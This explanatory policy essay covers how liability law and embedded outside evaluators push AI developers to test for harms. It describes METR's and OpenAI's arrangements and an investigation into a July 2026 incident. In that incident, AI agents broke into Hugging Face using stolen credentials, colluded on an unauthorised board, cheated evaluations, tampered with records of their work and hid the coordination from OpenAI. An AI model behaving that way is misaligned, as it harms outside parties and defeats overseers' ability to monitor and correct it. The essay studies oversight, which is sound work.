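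Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must keep the relevant records. If it destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, a court can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable. When Epic Games sued Google over its app store, the judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, which disappeared after a day unless someone changed the setting. In 2023 he told the jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case.

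A company that commissions a report and shreds it risks a damaging jury instruction, but no comparable penalty applies to a company that rejects the proposed study, because it has destroyed nothing. Companies can also have lawyers direct an investigation, which keeps some of the communications confidential. That may encourage a company to investigate, but it also keeps the analysis from people the product has injured.

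Under a 2005 federal law, American hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to specialised safety organisations. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain those analyses, but they can still obtain patients' medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's analysis of why its monitor failed while still giving victims access to the logs. This would help where lawyers are discouraging honest reviews, but developers could also use it to hide bad findings unless a regulator could read them.

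### What Europe will presume from missing evidence

The EU's new product liability directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, but does have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data.

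If the injured person presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

Suppose a claim is worth 100. With a damaging internal study in evidence, the company would have an 80% chance of losing, and without the study a 30% chance. Before the directive, a company that managed to hide the study could reduce its expected loss from 80 to 30. If the directive's presumption brings its chance of losing back to 80%, hiding the study saves it nothing. But a company that never ran the study still expects to lose only 30, because the order to disclose covers only evidence at its disposal. The company may have to compile or sort existing data, but it doesn't have to run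 a new experiment.

Other parts of the directive reduce that remaining advantage, because they may let a claimant win even when the company has no relevant records. A court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A claimant might argue that the AI Act's duty to evaluate models is such a requirement. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

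Companies keep one defence based on ignorance. They can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may limit this defence. Refusing to run an established test doesn't help, because the defence depends on what was discoverable, not on what the company knew. The defence would protect a developer from liability for a slow psychological effect that no available method could have detected. But if an industry leaves a subject unstudied for long enough, its members may find it easier to argue that the danger was undiscoverable.

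### Strict liability and negligence for AI harms

American courts have not settled which liability standard applies to AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. Plaintiffs would then have to show that a company was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model. That is difficult while the industry's norms are still forming. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

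Shavell showed that strict liability removes the incentive to stay ignorant. Courts also don't have to work out who proposed which test. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, notes that even under a fault standard, some failures are themselves enough evidence of fault. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software.

The advantage of strict liability depends on whether victims can trace the harm. When an agent breaks into a company's systems, the company may be able to identify it from network logs, so strict liability would give the agent's developer a strong reason to look for break-ins. It is harder to trace the cause when a user becomes isolated over two years, because there is no such log and other things in the user's life could explain the change. Proving the cause may require a long-term study that nobody has run. For harms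 like this, a duty to test would do more to make developers look for the harm than a change in the standard of liability.

Contracts can also shift liability away from the company best placed to test. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that British law gives large developers far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are poorly placed to spot risks. Even under strict liability, a developer that has shifted its losses to a small retailer has little reason to search for faults, while the retailer has a reason to search but can't see the training records.

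Some legislators have proposed reducing liability for developers that publish safety documents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from the one that became law, would as introduced have shielded frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Recklessness usually requires awareness of a risk, so a developer that had avoided learning about a danger would have found it easier to claim the shield than one that had studied it and released the model anyway.

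### Regulators' questions, share listings and insurance

A regulator can sometimes find out that a company hasn't run a test just by asking. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the negative effects of chatbot companions on children. Companies must answer such orders even if the commission doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. A company that has done no testing has to say so, which lets the commission distinguish untested products from badly tested ones. The answers don't automatically become public, so parents may not benefit from them for years.

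A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe the material risks to investors, and it is liable for seriously misleading statements in its registration documents even if it made them honestly. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, but they have a defense if they can show that they investigated reasonably, which gives them a reason to ask what the company has tested. But they are asking about risks to the share price, so they may not ask about harms that cost the company nothing.

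Insurers could also demand evidence, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk, but they can instead decline to cover it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use optional standard wording that excludes harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. An insurer that uses the exclusion has no need to ask how often a chatbot fails. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges cover for AI agents, instead publishes a safety standard and has outsiders audit its customers against it. This gives companies that deploy agents a commercial reason to commission tests, at least for the failures their policies cover.

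## Outside evaluators and the limits on what they may examine

An outside evaluator can look for faults that a company would rather not find, because the evaluator won't have to fix them or compensate anyone. AI developers have let outsiders test some models before release since at least 2023. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began giving outsiders access to their training, monitoring and internal use of models, the areas about which public audits reveal least. Both companies gave this access voluntarily, so they could limit it.

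### The terms of access

Six employees of METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, now work in Anthropic's offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and can use internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive details from what they publish, but it can't veto their reports.

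Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety evidence, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that evidence and tell the public their conclusions. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also work as evaluators for Anthropic, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

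OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities within that run.

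Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce will also work within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

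In September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz argues that these agreements fall short of that pledge because OpenAI grants access according to what each evaluation needs. An evaluator who finds a clue in one training run may need permission to follow it into another.

The UK's AI Security Institute is publicly funded but depends on developers' consent. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the British institute and others, and that outside testers received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. Early access gives a developer time to fix what the testers find. However, Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had not given the British institute the pre-release access the government expected.

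| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Anthropic proposed a broad role: checking safety practices, reporting incidents and assessing models | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a scope | The institute, for the models it receives |
| What evaluators can see | Much of what an employee can see | The models, data and records that OpenAI provides for each assessment | Models that developers choose to share |
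| Who can redact or delay | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Depends on the agreement with each developer |
| Who pays | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | METR takes no payment; OpenAI supplies access and computing power | British taxpayers |
| Who can end it | Anthropic | OpenAI, which need not renew the agreements | Any developer, by withholding its next model |

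### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI let outsiders investigate its models' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face while its own inquiry was under way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the investigators could examine. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days between July 29 and August 16.

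OpenAI set the investigation to cover June 26 to July 13, though almost all the records the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. The investigators had seven questions, on topics including the order of events, how the AI agents worked together, why agents joined the attack, and how they tried to tamper with records of their own work.

The agreement left out several subjects:

- earlier incidents during training
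- the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure
- the root causes of the agents' behaviour
- OpenAI's investigation process and its planned remedies

The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking its claims was also outside their scope.

OpenAI's staff received a security alert on June 27, within the agreed dates, and let the evaluation continue. But the seven questions concerned the agents' conduct, not the staff's, so the investigation couldn't show whether anyone at OpenAI had avoided looking further, and the public has only the company's account of how it handled the alert.

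The investigators also couldn't query the research model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI had an obvious safety reason to lock away a model that had just attacked another company, but this meant the investigators could only read what the model had written. They couldn't change its instructions or task and run it again to find out what would have stopped it.

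Even the material the three investigators received was too much for them to read. It included about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. To read the transcripts alone during their six days at OpenAI, each investigator would have had to finish about 72 a day. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI supplied the computing power, worth about $400,000.

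The investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a change to Hugging Face's files under a misleading description. One model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and a second model, asked to check the summary, suggested that it had overstated the concern. The investigators found no evidence that either error was deliberate, but the episode shows why they would have needed more time to read the evidence themselves.

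OpenAI was more cooperative than the agreement required. It had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice. After they pointed out gaps in the transcripts, it provided a fuller set for the last visit, though a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in the private one. The investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

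### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had wider access at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

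METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The estimate was based partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggested that the two ratios might differ because the earlier figures for Anthropic were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

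METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

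Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how it uses AI to speed up research could help competitors do the same. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who doubts METR's interpretation can't check it. A second evaluator could examine the same evidence in confidence and publicly report whether it agreed with METR, without revealing the details to competitors.

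METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in August about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public August report with the private version the evaluators had read, which was less definite. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Its central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied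 an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public report therefore understated the acceleration, mainly through its wording rather than a large error in the number. Readers would have thought that Anthropic had ruled out a factor of two, when it had not. Anthropic may have chosen the wording honestly, since it believed its estimate was probably too high. Either way, only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed the difference.

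### Whether invited evaluators are independent

Critics argue that evaluators can't hold a company to account if the company is free to send them away. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

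The Hugging Face investigators provide some of the best evidence for this criticism. They write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI didn't need to threaten them, because evaluators have a reason to be tactful if they want to be invited back.

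The employees whom evaluators interview also depend on the company for their jobs. OpenAI dismissed METR's contact there for disputed reasons, and this may have made other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

Money is less of a problem for METR. It doesn't take payment for these assessments, and it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it still needs access to unreleased models, and it can't do this work without Anthropic's permission. Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally.

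The main reply is that these evaluators have published facts outsiders could not have obtained otherwise. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* notes that the investigators expanded on what OpenAI had presented. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that only a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI to the coordination, and none did.

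METR's history with Anthropic is also evidence that an evaluator can criticize a company and keep its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the detail and framing of its questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access. A company that wanted flattering reviews would probably have chosen another evaluator, though METR may still have withheld criticisms it would have published if its access had been guaranteed.

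Companies also have a security reason to control access, because every evaluator with copies of a developer's most valuable information gives thieves another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The risk of theft is a better reason to make evaluators work on the company's own computers than to limit their questions.

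Stronger rights of access wouldn't solve every problem. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also points out that developers rarely make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. Until they do, an evaluator's verdict depends heavily on judgement, and other researchers need to see the evidence to challenge it. Redactions therefore do more harm in AI than in a field with standard tests.

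### Evaluators with stronger powers

Some proposals would let outsiders investigate without a developer's invitation. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who test their products in good faith or close those researchers' accounts. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but a company can still ban them. A legal guarantee would let researchers study questions that a developer had avoided, such as how a chatbot responds to a user in distress over several weeks. Its main weakness is that uninvited testers can reach only what customers can use, so they could not have tested the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face or read its training records.

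Accident investigators can go further. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena documents and witnesses, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to resist. An investigator of AI incidents with similar powers could have chosen its own dates and questions after the Hugging Face incident, and asked OpenAI's staff why they let the evaluation continue in June. But accident investigators start only after someone notices an accident. They would not have helped while Anthropic's records of three break-ins went unread, and there may never be an incident to investigate when a user slowly becomes isolated.

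Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. American bank examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's records, and the bank can't dismiss them. The agencies they work for can also order the bank to correct problems. The examiners' main weakness is that they may find a problem and fail to act on it, especially after years of working with the bank's staff. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Examiners' findings are also mostly confidential, so the public could learn less about Anthropic from a close copy of this system than it does from METR now.

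In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating a body to test advanced models before deployment. Such a body could hire specialists and update its tests faster than a legislature could. But if the developers fund it and help to write the tests, they can leave out questions whose answers might hurt them all, such as how heavy use affects people over several years. Testing only before deployment would also miss much of what happens during training and internal use.

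Elon Musk has suggested that developers test one another's models. A rival would have a strong reason to find faults, but also a reason to exaggerate them and learn trade secrets.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI supports it. A legal requirement would address the critics' complaint that a company can end the arrangement whenever it likes, but a developer that could choose its evaluator and set the questions would keep much of its present control. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She also wants measurement standards, ways to tell affected outsiders about failed safety checks, and a requirement that companies fix the deficiencies.
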